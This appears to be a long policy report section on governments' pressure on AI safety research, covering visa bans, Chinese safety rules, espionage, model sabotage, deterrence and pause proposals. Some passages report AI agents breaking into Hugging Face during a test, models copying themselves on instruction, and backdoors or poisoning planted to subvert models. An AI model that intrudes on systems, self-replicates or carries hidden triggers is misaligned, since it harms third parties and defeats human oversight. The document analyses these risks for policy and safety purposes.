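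Rubio used immigration law, which lets him exclude foreigners whose presence could have "potentially serious adverse foreign policy consequences" (Michigan Public (2025)). Officials did not have to accuse the five of a crime. *Trump Bars Global Censorship Agents From Entering US* quotes a statement in which the State Department accepted that their conduct might have been legal in their own countries (Mitchell (2025)). The French and German governments called the bans unacceptable intimidation, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Sanctions Former EU Official, Others in Swipe at Europe* (2025).

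Rubio's concern was serious, because European regulators can fine American platforms, which may respond by removing posts that American law protects, and Americans have no vote in the EU. But he responded to alleged pressure on speech by punishing people for their own advocacy, and the groups they lead both campaign and publish research.

All five were barred over online speech. Breton had also overseen the European Union's AI Act, but Rubio did not give that as the reason. The case matters to AI safety because the same legal power could just as easily be used against a foreign scientist who urged Brussels to restrict an American model.

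Ahmed was a permanent resident of the United States, and Mitchell reported that Ahmed and Breton were subject to deportation. Ahmed sued, and on 25 December a federal judge in New York temporarily barred officials from detaining or deporting him. The four without American residence had far less chance of a hearing. In *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972), American professors challenged the exclusion of a Belgian Marxist scholar whom they had invited to speak, and the Supreme Court refused to question the government's stated reason.

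### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

On 30 September 2026 a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers. Axios described the investigation as an inquiry into AI safety that had been going on for weeks. It had reportedly begun before OpenAI disclosed that during a test in July its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

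The FTC enforces the law against unfair and deceptive business practices and can compel companies to produce documents. If a developer exaggerated its safeguards or let a test harm outsiders, an investigation would be ordinary oversight, and safety researchers might learn from the result. Developers can also afford lawyers, unlike most independent groups.

Even a legitimate FTC inquiry could make companies less willing to record their failures, as the Pentagon's sanctions could. The FTC could reduce this risk by treating companies that report failures promptly and honestly more leniently than those that conceal them. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also helps to lead the Super Intelligence Force, so companies may doubt that the inquiry is independent of the White House. There is no public evidence that the FTC has used the inquiry against researchers.

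### What AI safety means in Chinese policy

The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and officials use it for risks as different as a model escaping human control and a chatbot criticising the Communist Party. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in force since August 2023, require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values". They forbid content that incites people to subvert the state or overthrow the socialist system, along with fraud, discrimination and violence.

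A 2024 technical standard turned these rules into tests. Developers had to keep a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks, and the first group of risks was content that violates core socialist values. A model had to refuse at least 95% of the questions it should not answer and no more than 5% of those it should. A high score could therefore mean that a model avoids explaining how to make a weapon, avoids discussing Chinese politics, or both.

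Official Chinese policy also covers the dangers that Western safety researchers study. In September 2024 China's cybersecurity standards committee published an *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which warned that AI might one day acquire resources, copy itself and try to seize control from humans. A second version, published a year later, made preventing loss of control one of its principles. The subject is therefore not taboo in China, and a researcher who studies it can cite government policy in support.

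The 2023 rules on political content do not cover universities and companies that study generative AI without offering it to the public in China. So a scientist can test an uncensored model in a laboratory without breaking them. The rules are a greater burden on safety teams at companies with public products, because those teams have to spend part of their time on political content.

Much of the published safety research comes from universities and laboratories that depend on the state. In December 2024 a team at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that two open models could copy themselves. The team gave each model software tools and told it to make a separate, working copy of itself on the same computer. Meta's Llama succeeded in 50% of attempts and Alibaba's Qwen in 90%. Because the models were told to do this, the experiment showed that they could copy themselves, not that they would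 try to escape without being told. Despite the university's dependence on the state, the team was free to publish an alarming result about a leading Chinese company's model.

In July 2025, the government-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, published a framework for managing frontier AI risks, including loss of control. Published papers show what officials allowed, but not which proposals they rejected or which results authors left out.

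### Travel limits and international forums

In February 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities were telling leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Its unnamed sources said officials feared that travellers might reveal confidential information about China's progress, or that the United States might have an executive detained as a bargaining chip, which China believed had happened when Canada arrested a Huawei executive in 2018. People who went anyway had to report their plans beforehand and describe their meetings afterwards.

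The next month The Information reported that some employees of DeepSeek could no longer travel abroad freely and that its parent company was holding their passports. The two reports are consistent, but both rely on unnamed sources, and the authorities published no rule that outsiders could check. It is unclear how many people the limits covered, how long they lasted, or whether the state or the company decided to take the passports.

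The aim seems to have been to protect commercial and military secrets, much as the American order on Anthropic's models was meant to keep foreigners from using them. AI safety researchers could be affected because they often work in the same laboratories as the people who build the models. Scientists who must report every foreign meeting may also speak less freely at those meetings.

Some prominent Chinese scholars still speak to foreign audiences about extreme risks. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University and Zeng Yi of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance took part in Sanders's panel on 29 April 2026 with the North American researchers Max Tegmark and David Krueger. Xue rejected the idea that the United States and China were in an "AI race" (Axios' *Sanders splits with Washington on AI arms race with China* (2026)). According to the newsletter Pekingnology, both Chinese speakers called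 for cooperation on safety standards, technical protocols and risk prevention.

Tsinghua publicized the Capitol Hill event. *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, 2026), published by Xue's own institute, called it a joint warning about existential risk. The institute then published a transcript of the questions and answers (Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, 2026). Chinese researchers can evidently say abroad that AI might threaten human survival, at least if they are senior and well connected.

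Xue also chairs a committee on AI governance backed by the science ministry, according to Fox News, and his call for cooperation matched his government's stated policy. The panel is therefore weak evidence of what happens to a junior scientist who accuses a Chinese laboratory of hiding a dangerous result, or who argues abroad that the army should not use a certain model. The lack of public examples could mean that scientists don't want to say such things or that they know not to.

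The harshest public reaction came from Americans, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the investor Marc Andreessen, who criticised Sanders for including the Chinese speakers. Sanders replied that if President Trump could sit down with President Xi, scientists from the two countries could do the same (Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026)). Critics had grounds to ask whom the Chinese speakers represented, since both have official ties. But six weeks later Cotton cited the panel in a letter to prosecutors, which gives American scientists a reason to avoid the next one.

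### Whether researchers can contest the pressure

An American researcher who loses a grant can sue, publish the termination letter and talk to reporters, and many did all three. But lawsuits are slow. Although Lin acted within weeks of the lawsuit, the appeals panel ruled on the Californian grants 13 months after the agencies had cancelled them. The NSF's guidance covers restored projects whose lead scientist had already left the university. Foreigners abroad have weaker rights. A group named in a senator's letter can answer in public, but it has no decision to appeal until an agency acts on the letter.

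Chinese law lets the authorities stop citizens who might endanger national security from leaving the country. Citizens can sue government bodies over many administrative decisions, but courts do not hear cases about acts of state in defence or foreign affairs, or about official guidance that is not compulsory. A scientist whom an official only advises not to travel would therefore struggle to challenge that advice in court, and could lose a job or future permission to travel by complaining publicly.

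No Chinese AI researcher is publicly known to have contested the travel limits in court or in the press. The researchers best placed to complain also have the most to lose, so their silence does not show that they accept the limits. Lawsuits in the United States have forced agencies to disclose how many grants they cancelled and how they chose which ones to cancel, but nobody has obtained comparable records about the travel limits in China.

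## Espionage and sabotage by foreign states

The travel limits in China and the American export order on Claude both grew partly out of fear of foreign spies. Foreign states can harm safety research by stealing a leading company's work, which leaves that company less time to make its models safe, or by corrupting its models and tests. Companies' precautions against spies can also shut out the independent researchers who check their claims. The public record contains several cases of theft and copying, but no confirmed case of a state sabotaging a leading AI model and no known operation aimed specifically at safety work.

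### How theft shortens the time for safety

A company that is six months ahead of its rivals can spend some of those months testing and repairing a model before release. If a rival steals the model's weights, it can run the same model as soon as it has enough computers, and it can retrain its copy to remove the safeguards. The leader keeps its staff, its computers and its plans for the next model, but it now seems to have much more to lose by delaying a release for testing.

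*Racing to the Precipice*, by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, turns this idea into a simple model. Each team chooses a level of care, s, from 0 to 1. Care slows a team down, so the team with the highest ability minus s wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams.

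Suppose two teams know each other's abilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ and takes a level of care s. The follower can win only by taking less care than s − Δ, which is worth almost s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s, where e is the enmity between the teams. The follower gains by taking less care whenever s is greater than Δ/e, so the most care the leader can take without losing is Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1. If enmity is 1 and the lead is 0.6, the leader can choose a care level of 0.6, which leaves a 40% chance of disaster. If spies help the follower cut the lead to 0.2, the chance of disaster rises to 80%.

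*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, an essay on the lessons of atomic spying, uses this model to argue that people who care about AI safety should oppose espionage even if they don't mind which side wins. The essay also describes a model by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe in which a hostile follower that is far behind may take extreme risks because it has no other chance of winning. Spying that narrowed the gap could then make the follower more careful. One reader objected that without spying a leader could not know it was ahead, and would have to assume that its rivals were level with it. These are good reasons not to trust the percentages. But hostility raises the risk in both models, and discovering foreign spies seldom makes a government less hostile. Stealing safety techniques is the exception, since a rival that copies a good safeguard may make its own models less dangerous.

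### What the atomic spies achieved

Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, gives some idea of how much time theft can save. According to *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, fewer than one in a thousand of the project's employees spied for Moscow, but they passed on about 10,000 pages of technical material. Two spies separately supplied the design of the plutonium bomb, which reassured Soviet scientists that the FBI had not planted a false one. Spies also supplied methods of separating uranium isotopes, the layout of the Oak Ridge plant and, in one case, 162 micrograms of uranium-235.

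The Soviet Union tested a copy of the American bomb on 29 August 1949. The historian David Holloway estimated that it could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without spies, so spying probably saved two to three years. Another historian, Michael Gordin, doubts that spying saved any time, because Soviet scientists laboriously checked everything they received, though he accepts that it saved "much uncertainty". The essay treats Holloway's figure as an informed guess but agrees with him, for the sensible reason that checking a design is usually easier than inventing one. The spies' contribution is harder to isolate because Soviet engineers also used the Smyth Report, the official account of the project that the Americans had published, as a textbook.

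Security measures during and after the Manhattan Project were hard on scientists. General Leslie Groves, the project's director, divided the work into compartments so that few of them understood the whole, partly to keep Congress from learning the project's cost. This secrecy kept information from Congress more effectively than from Soviet intelligence. After the war, the United States deported Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born aerospace engineer, over unproven allegations of spying, and he went on to build missiles for China. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had run the Los Alamos laboratory, lost his security clearance in 1954 after a hearing about his loyalty. The US government did not annul that decision until 2022.

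The comparison with AI works best for engineering knowledge, such as how to connect thousands of chips in a data centre. It probably understates what a thief could gain from weights. A bomb design is useless without plutonium, which took the Soviet Union years of industrial work to produce, whereas weights need only computers to run. But a stolen bomb design stayed useful for years, while a frontier model can fall behind within months, so a thief would have to steal again or use the stolen model to build a better one.

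### Prosecutions, breaches and official accusations

The best-documented prosecution is that of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that he copied more than 500 confidential files to a personal account over about a year. The files described the hardware and software of the data centres where Google trains AI models. During this time, a Chinese start-up offered him a senior job, and he later founded his own company in China.

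In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage requires proof that the thief knew or intended that a foreign government would benefit. The US Department of Justice announced in *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* that he had stolen the secrets for China's benefit. But Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the espionage convictions on 20 August. He had seen no sign at trial that Ding's colleagues in China were "affiliated with the government", according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). In an earlier order, quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026), he had found "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and his company.

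The trade-secret convictions stood (The Standard, *Ex Google engineers conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*). On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison (Miller (2026), *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding had applied to a talent programme backed by the Chinese government, but the judge had to decide what Ding intended between May 2022 and April 2023. The courts have therefore established that an employee stole AI secrets, but not that a state was behind the theft.

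The next case is still an allegation. In October 2026 prosecutors charged Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer at OpenAI, with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room (The Tribune, *Saudi National OpenAI engineer arrested for installing covert audio device*). His lawyer pointed out that prosecutors had not accused him of stealing trade secrets or acting as a foreign agent (Mint, *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies*). OpenAI said it had found no sign that he improperly accessed or transferred model weights or source code. Investigators had not established that anyone else directed him (PJ Media, *FBI Arrests OpenAI Engineer Over a Hidden Listening Device*, 2026). Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, nevertheless used the arrest to argue that winning the "global super intelligence race" was a matter of national security.

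The US government has made broader accusations about distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the answers of a better one. In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of doing this on an industrial scale since at least late 2024. The agencies assessed that the Chinese government "likely" knew (Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns*, 2026). Anthropic made a similar claim the same month, attributing more than 151 million exchanges with Claude, from over 3,500 fraudulent accounts, to people linked to Alibaba (Süddeutsche Zeitung's *KI-Firma Anthropic*). The agencies and Anthropic have access to evidence that outsiders lack, but Anthropic also has a commercial interest in stopping its rivals, and no court has tested either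 claim.

Distillation copies a model's behaviour without taking its weights. It still narrows a leader's advantage, and the copy may lack the original's safeguards. Michael Kratsios, a White House official, made a similar point in April, but he was referring to guardrails that keep a model "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking" (Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026)). Losing protection against biological or cyber misuse would matter far more for safety.

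Attempts to break into AI companies are harder to attribute. In October 2024 OpenAI disclosed that a suspected China-based group had sent its employees malicious emails, which its defences blocked. In July 2026 independent security researchers used Claude to reach OpenAI's private code through an employee's account. They stopped and told the company, and people familiar with its systems do not think the code repository contained model weights (Mint's *Hackers used Anthropic’s Claude to break into OpenAI*). A well-funded intelligence agency would presumably have gone further and not told the company.

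| Case | Status | Foreign government's role |
|---|---|---|
| Google files, 2022–2023 | Conviction for trade-secret theft | Not proven at trial |
| Emails to OpenAI staff, disclosed 2024 | OpenAI's account | Not established |
| Distillation, since late 2024 | Accusations by US agencies and companies | "Likely" knew, according to the agencies |
| OpenAI code, July 2026 | Confirmed by OpenAI | None |
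| OpenAI recorder, September 2026 | Criminal charge | None alleged in the charge |

Security reviews suggest that more intrusions could succeed. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) summarises a Financial Times report that reviewers rated both companies' security at or just below level three out of five. If they used the scale that RAND published in 2024, level three should stop criminal gangs and many dishonest employees. Only level five on that scale is meant to withstand the most determined operations by the most capable states.

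In every case where the target is known, it was commercially valuable: data-centre designs, source code, executives' plans, or a model's reasoning and coding abilities. These cases do not support suspicions that agencies covertly target safety advocates. But safety teams do have secrets worth stealing. A list of unfixed ways to bypass a model's safeguards would be very useful to a hostile agency, and a small non-profit tester may find it harder to protect such a list than a large company would.

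### Sabotage of models and tests

*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) distinguishes sabotage, which makes a model perform worse, from subversion, which secretly trains it to serve the attacker. An attacker can attempt either by poisoning the model (tampering with its training data). Ordinary performance tests should reveal most sabotage. Subversion is harder to find because a model may behave normally until a particular signal appears.

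Either attack would mislead safety researchers. Evaluators might report that a model is safe when it contains hidden behaviour that their tests never triggered. They might also blame the developer's training method for a failure that an intruder caused, and spend months on the wrong problem. An attacker could also mislead them by altering the test records, without changing the model.

Banerjee and Aarne report that in 2025 an outside security researcher planted a hidden way around the safeguards of DeepSeek R1, a widely used model. They think states are unlikely to sabotage models at present levels of ability, because the United States and China are not in an urgent race and AI is not yet essential to developing weapons. Clayton's remarks suggest that American officials already see a race, so the first reason is weakening.

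This threat may also help safety research, because finding a loyalty that a foreign agency planted in a model requires much the same methods as finding a dangerous goal that arose by accident. A government that cares little about accidental dangers may still fund research into detecting planted loyalties because it fears China. Banerjee and Aarne want the US government to fund such research and to have intelligence agencies test AI companies' defences.

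### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Some strategists think the threat of sabotage could keep the peace. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that states would disable any rival's AI project that was about to give the rival dominance. The paper calls this "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which each side can destroy the other even after being attacked. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, wrote the paper.

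The argument depends on four premises:

- A state that alone controlled AI far beyond human ability could overpower its rivals, or lose control of the AI and endanger everyone.
- Rivals would notice such a project in time, because it needs huge data centres and many staff.
- They could stop it, at first with covert cyberattacks and in the last resort by bombing data centres.
- They would rather risk retaliation than let the project succeed.

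If all four hold, no state can expect to complete a bid for dominance, so none has much reason to begin one. Development then slows even without a treaty, which leaves more time for safety work. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang believed that this deterrence already existed in rough form. To make it more stable, they recommended that states build data centres far from cities, let rivals see more of what they are doing, and explain in advance how they would escalate.

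*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes a similar "threat of sabotage" scenario. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that favours an international halt to frontier AI development. They agree that the scenario could slow AI with little cooperation, but they are unsure how likely or stable it is and think it carries a high risk of war.

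Barnett and Scher's main doubt is whether states could detect and stop a dangerous project before its developers finish it in secret. If a rival needs four months to notice the project and two more to prepare an attack, a project that takes five months would be finished before the attack. Huge training runs are fairly visible today, but a small amount of further training on an existing model might be enough for a dangerous advance, and satellites would not detect it. Barnett and Scher also point out that companies would need security strong enough to keep model weights from terrorists but weak enough for foreign governments to watch and interfere. Defenders would learn from each attack, so attackers might run out of methods that work.

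The comparison with nuclear deterrence is weak here. Nuclear retaliation would follow an unmistakable strike, but under MAIM a state would have to attack first, relying on an intelligence estimate about a data centre that might only be training a commercial product. The victim could treat the attack as an act of war. Leaders who foresee this may never carry out the threat, and it won't deter rivals who don't believe it.

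Even successful deterrence would not make AI safe. Barnett and Scher warn that the United States and China might trust each other not to seek dominance and still rush to build dangerous systems for economic reasons. They suggest that states could allow mutual monitoring and dismantle some data centres to give each other more warning. These steps would also help to verify a halt.

No government is publicly known to have sabotaged a rival's frontier model, even though American models advanced rapidly in 2026. This is weak evidence against the claim that MAIM is already in effect. Supporters of the claim could reply that no state has yet made an obvious bid for dominance, or that a covert attack might look like an ordinary technical failure.

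Under mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), states would deter each other from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage rival projects. Foreign agencies would have a strong reason to spy on safety researchers, whose evaluations are among the best evidence of how close a model is to a dangerous ability. A government that feared an attack might classify the most alarming results, but deterrence would work better if both sides published them, because neither would then have to guess how close the other was. An attack on a data centre would also disrupt the safety experiments running on the same computers.

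### What secrecy costs outside researchers

AI companies have begun to behave more like defence contractors. OpenAI has warned employees about strangers who strike up conversations at playgrounds, according to Mint's article on secret-stealing spies, and Anthropic and Google have given similar warnings. In November, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reported that companies were recruiting former intelligence staff.

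These precautions are justified, but some burden people because of where they were born. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google employ many foreign nationals, and China produces much of the world's leading AI talent. Several Trump administration officials have called employing Chinese nationals a security vulnerability. Qian's deportation shows how excluding a scientist on suspicion can give a rival the expertise it wanted. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* adds that strict background checks could weaken the most conscientious companies if less careful competitors hire the candidates those companies reject.

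Fear of theft also hinders outside researchers. Some of the most useful safety research examines a model's internal workings, which requires access to its weights. A company that fears theft will not send the weights to universities, so researchers there have to study open models, which may differ from the most capable closed ones, or work under the company's supervision. They may also have to leave out of their papers any details the company considers a commercial secret.

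Defences against distillation can also interfere with independent evaluations. The September advisory recommended that companies look for accounts that run day and night or reach their usage limits soon after opening. It suggested quietly sending suspected copiers to a weaker model or varying the answers they receive. An evaluator running thousands of automated tests could look much like a copier. If a company confused the two, the tests would measure a different model and the evaluator might unknowingly publish the results. Registering researchers' accounts in advance would reduce this risk, but the company would then know who was testing its products.

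Companies could protect their weights and still allow outside scrutiny by letting approved researchers run experiments on the weights inside a secure system that releases only the results. Those results could be published once the company had repaired any serious weakness. This arrangement would take staff and computing time, and a company could still refuse researchers it disliked. Temporary restrictions also tend to last, as Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, warned other scientific fields: "once the controls come in, they don't go away fast".

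## A pause in AI development as a protection

If states interfere with safety research because they expect AI to make them powerful soon, slowing AI development might protect the researchers. A pause would halt the development of more capable models, and pacing would slow it. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* treats pacing as control over when developers in a given jurisdiction build AIs above a set level of capability. Someone would have to enforce either policy, most likely the same states whose interference researchers fear.

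### How a pause might protect researchers

The argument has four steps:

1. States interfere with safety research largely because they expect advanced AI to bring military and economic power soon.
2. When a rival might get that power first, each month of delay seems costly, and so does any finding that causes delay.
3. A pause makes each month matter less, so officials have less reason to silence researchers or take over their work.
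4. Researchers can use the time to secure their computers, publish their results and build institutions that can withstand pressure later.

The third step holds only if the pause binds rivals too. Suppose American officials think they are six months ahead of China, and a worrying evaluation would hold up a model for two months. Without a pause, that delay would use up a third of the lead. If both countries have stopped, the delay doesn't reduce the lead. If only American companies have stopped, the lead is already shrinking, and officials may have even less patience with people who find reasons to wait longer.

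The documented cases give the first step mixed support. Competition with China shaped the travel limits on Chinese researchers and CAISI's mission. But the Pentagon punished Anthropic over the use of models it already had, and the National Science Foundation cancelled grants for political reasons. A halt to new models would not have prevented either. The NSA also interfered with cryptography for decades, though there was no comparable race. But those decades support the last step, because cryptographers used them to publish, find allies and go to court.

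None of the main proposals for a pause rests on this argument. Barnett and Scher share its first premise, since they expect countries to interfere with AI development that could upset the balance of power, but they want a halt to prevent human extinction. The 2023 forum posts about intelligence agencies do not propose a pause as protection either. The post on clown attacks suggests that campaigning for a pause makes people targets, and it treats each additional year as another year in which someone might attack the community.

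A pause can increase the total risk of interference because it gives governments more time to interfere. Suppose safety researchers face a 10% chance of serious interference in each of the three years before AI becomes decisive. Their total risk is about 27%. If a five-year pause comes first, with a 3% risk in each year, the total rises to about 37%. The pause reduces the total only if researchers use it to build defences that sufficiently lower the later risk. If those defences cut the risk in the last three years from 10% to 4% a year, the total falls to about 24%.

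The more common argument for a pause is that the technical problems need time to solve. Leahy and Gabe, two campaigners writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, argue that all progress towards artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) should already have stopped. They estimate a more than 10% chance that everyone dies if it continues. They also accuse colleagues of hiding their own belief that it should stop in order to keep their influence. One reader replied that a person can honestly campaign for a $15 minimum wage while preferring $20.

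The two arguments can support different kinds of pause. A pause meant only to solve the technical problems could succeed even if all the remaining research took place in a secret government laboratory. But it would not protect researchers, because nobody outside the laboratory could check or publish the work.

### What the main proposals would stop

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking all AI companies to stop training models more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter called on governments to impose the pause if the companies would not agree quickly. No leading company stopped. Amodei argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a pause made little sense then because the models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently on their own, so researchers would have learned little from the extra time.

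Barnett and Scher, who work at MIRI, want something much stricter. Governments would first build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI work whenever they chose. At some point they would use it to halt the development and deployment of frontier models everywhere. The halt would last until the field had justified confidence that work could resume without a catastrophe, which might take decades.

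The "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 2026 asked for less than a pause. Its signatories wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI progress. Fortune (2026) quotes the letter's claim that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed it, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), which explained that no company could risk slowing down alone.

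Amodei took up the letter's phrase in September. He was worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help to build better AI models, and about the OpenAI agents that had attacked Hugging Face. Under his three-step plan, outside evaluators would work inside each company with the same access as employees, companies in democracies would agree on standards and limits, and democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Companies would keep training models, but more slowly. He hoped to gain a year or two before models became critically capable.

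In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and outlined a law instead. Companies would have to assess risks before training a frontier model or using it internally, and meet safety thresholds before advancing further. A new model could not be used to help build its successors for 60 to 90 days, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). According to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), the government could also block a model's release, training or internal use through a defined administrative process.

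| Proposal | What stops | Who decides | Who checks | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, 2023 | Training beyond GPT-4 | Companies, or else governments | No named body | At least six months pass |
| Barnett and Scher, 2025 | Frontier development and deployment | Governments together | Governments, by monitoring computing hardware | Confidence that work can safely resume |
| Employees' letter, July 2026 | Nothing yet | Governments | Tools still to be developed | No pause has begun |
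| Amodei, September 2026 | Unchecked progress, but not training | Companies and governments | Embedded evaluators | No fixed date |
| Amodei, November 2026 | Early use of new models to build successors, and any model the government blocks | Congress and regulators | Agencies, licensed testers and embedded evaluators | The wait ends, or the model meets the required standard |

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September that would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities. It would pause other advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules were in place. The proposed SAFE AI Act would limit the growth of AI capabilities.

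Anthropic has begun to follow its own proposals. It delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, and after training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model to improve later ones. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) called the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He assumed, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude would follow once self-improvement took off. Six 14-day waits would add only 84 days, whereas six 90-day waits would add almost 18 months. Even these figures overstate the delay, because people and older models could keep working during the waits.

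These waits would help outside researchers only if they could study the new model during the wait. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Anthropic's rule exempts safety work, so the company's own safety teams can use the model immediately. A similar exemption for independent testers would give them a useful head start.

### The enforcement problem

Enforcing a pause requires the power to search data centres and punish companies that break the rules. That would give the government legal access to the places where safety researchers work, and a reason to decide which experiments count as forbidden development. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, objected that Amodei wrote at length about making AI trustworthy but not about ensuring that the officials who could stop it are trustworthy too. Le Pogam has a stake in this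 because the AI industry would have to obey those officials, but that does not make the objection wrong.

The export-control order of June 2026, which cut off foreign testers but not CAISI, gives some idea of how a state might enforce a pause. A halt to training alone would do less harm, because researchers could still study every model already released. Their results might also stay useful for longer, since newer models wouldn't replace the ones they had tested. But the halt that Barnett and Scher propose also covers deployment. Unless it exempted research, it could cut independent scientists off from the models they most need to examine.

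Companies cannot easily avoid involving the government by making a pact among themselves, because competitors who agree to slow their products may break competition law. *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026) offers ways to reduce that risk. Amodei accepts that some kinds of coordination would need government support. An administration that permits a pact could threaten to withdraw its permission from a company whose safety team embarrassed it.

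Courts could reduce the danger that a government abuses its power to stop AI models. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, thezvi quotes Anthropic's head of federal affairs as saying the company wanted the Commerce Department to be able to ask a federal court to block a dangerous model, supported by an independent evaluator's assessment. Under that arrangement, Commerce Secretary Lutnick would have needed evidence and a judge's approval before shutting down Fable 5. thezvi considered the draft bill unacceptable as a safety law. Requiring more proof before a government can stop a model makes the power harder to abuse, but also leaves a truly dangerous model in use for longer.

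Enforcement also depends on the government wanting a pause. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected Amodei's proposed slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to hold China back. A government that accepts a pause only under pressure is likely to look for exceptions, especially for its own projects.

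### Spies, hidden projects and underground research

Verifying a pause would fall partly to intelligence agencies. They can find large data centres by satellite, trace chip shipments, or recruit an engineer who knows about a secret training run. To do this well, they would need to know who has the skills to build a frontier model. Many safety researchers have those skills, so an agency enforcing a pause would have a legitimate reason to monitor them.

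The monitoring would probably grow as the pause went on. If a dangerous model needs 32,000 chips today and better methods halve that number every year, 1,000 chips will be enough after five years. Governments would then have to inspect much smaller computing centres or restrict the spread of better methods. Barnett and Scher list protecting "algorithmic secrets" among the problems a halt must solve. Such restrictions could affect safety research, because a paper on how a model reasons may also help someone build a better one. A long pause could therefore bring back the prepublication review that cryptographers accepted in the 1980s, this time with legal force.

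A state could also cheat on a pause. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspection system, and then ran a huge secret weapons programme. When anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed more than 60 people, officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned much of what they knew about the programme from a scientist who defected in 1989. Intelligence agencies can help to expose a violation, but governments cannot rely on them to do it in time.

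Companies and private groups might also continue in secret. Critics of a pause argue that driving development underground would make safety research much harder, because outsiders would not know what the developers were building. Some people who want AI development to stop would welcome a move underground. They think each discovery depends on the one before, and that a small secret group would advance slowly because it could not learn from other groups' discoveries, sell products or raise money openly. Some of them also think that safety researchers learn little of value from today's developers.

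A pause may well slow a small private group, which would struggle to hide and pay for a huge data centre. This argument is much less convincing for a military laboratory with a secret budget, stolen research and thousands of chips. Slower progress also does not protect researchers who have lost all contact with the people building the most dangerous systems.

### Mutual inspection and limits on hardware

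Supporters of a pause can answer that no state would have to trust another, or enforce the rules alone. If American inspectors checked Chinese data centres and Chinese inspectors checked American ones, each government would have a rival watching its secret projects. The United States and the Soviet Union did something similar under the 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles, when each stationed inspectors outside a missile plant in the other's country. AI inspectors would have a harder job, because the same computers can train a forbidden model or run a permitted one.

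Controlling hardware makes the task easier because frontier training still requires many thousands of specialised chips, which are far easier to track than researchers' ideas. An agreement could require states to register large stocks of chips and let inspectors check what the chips are running. This would also reduce the need to spy on individuals, at least while training stays so expensive. But all states would have to face similar limits. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei wants to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips during any slowdown. That might preserve the American lead, but it gives Beijing little reason to admit inspectors.

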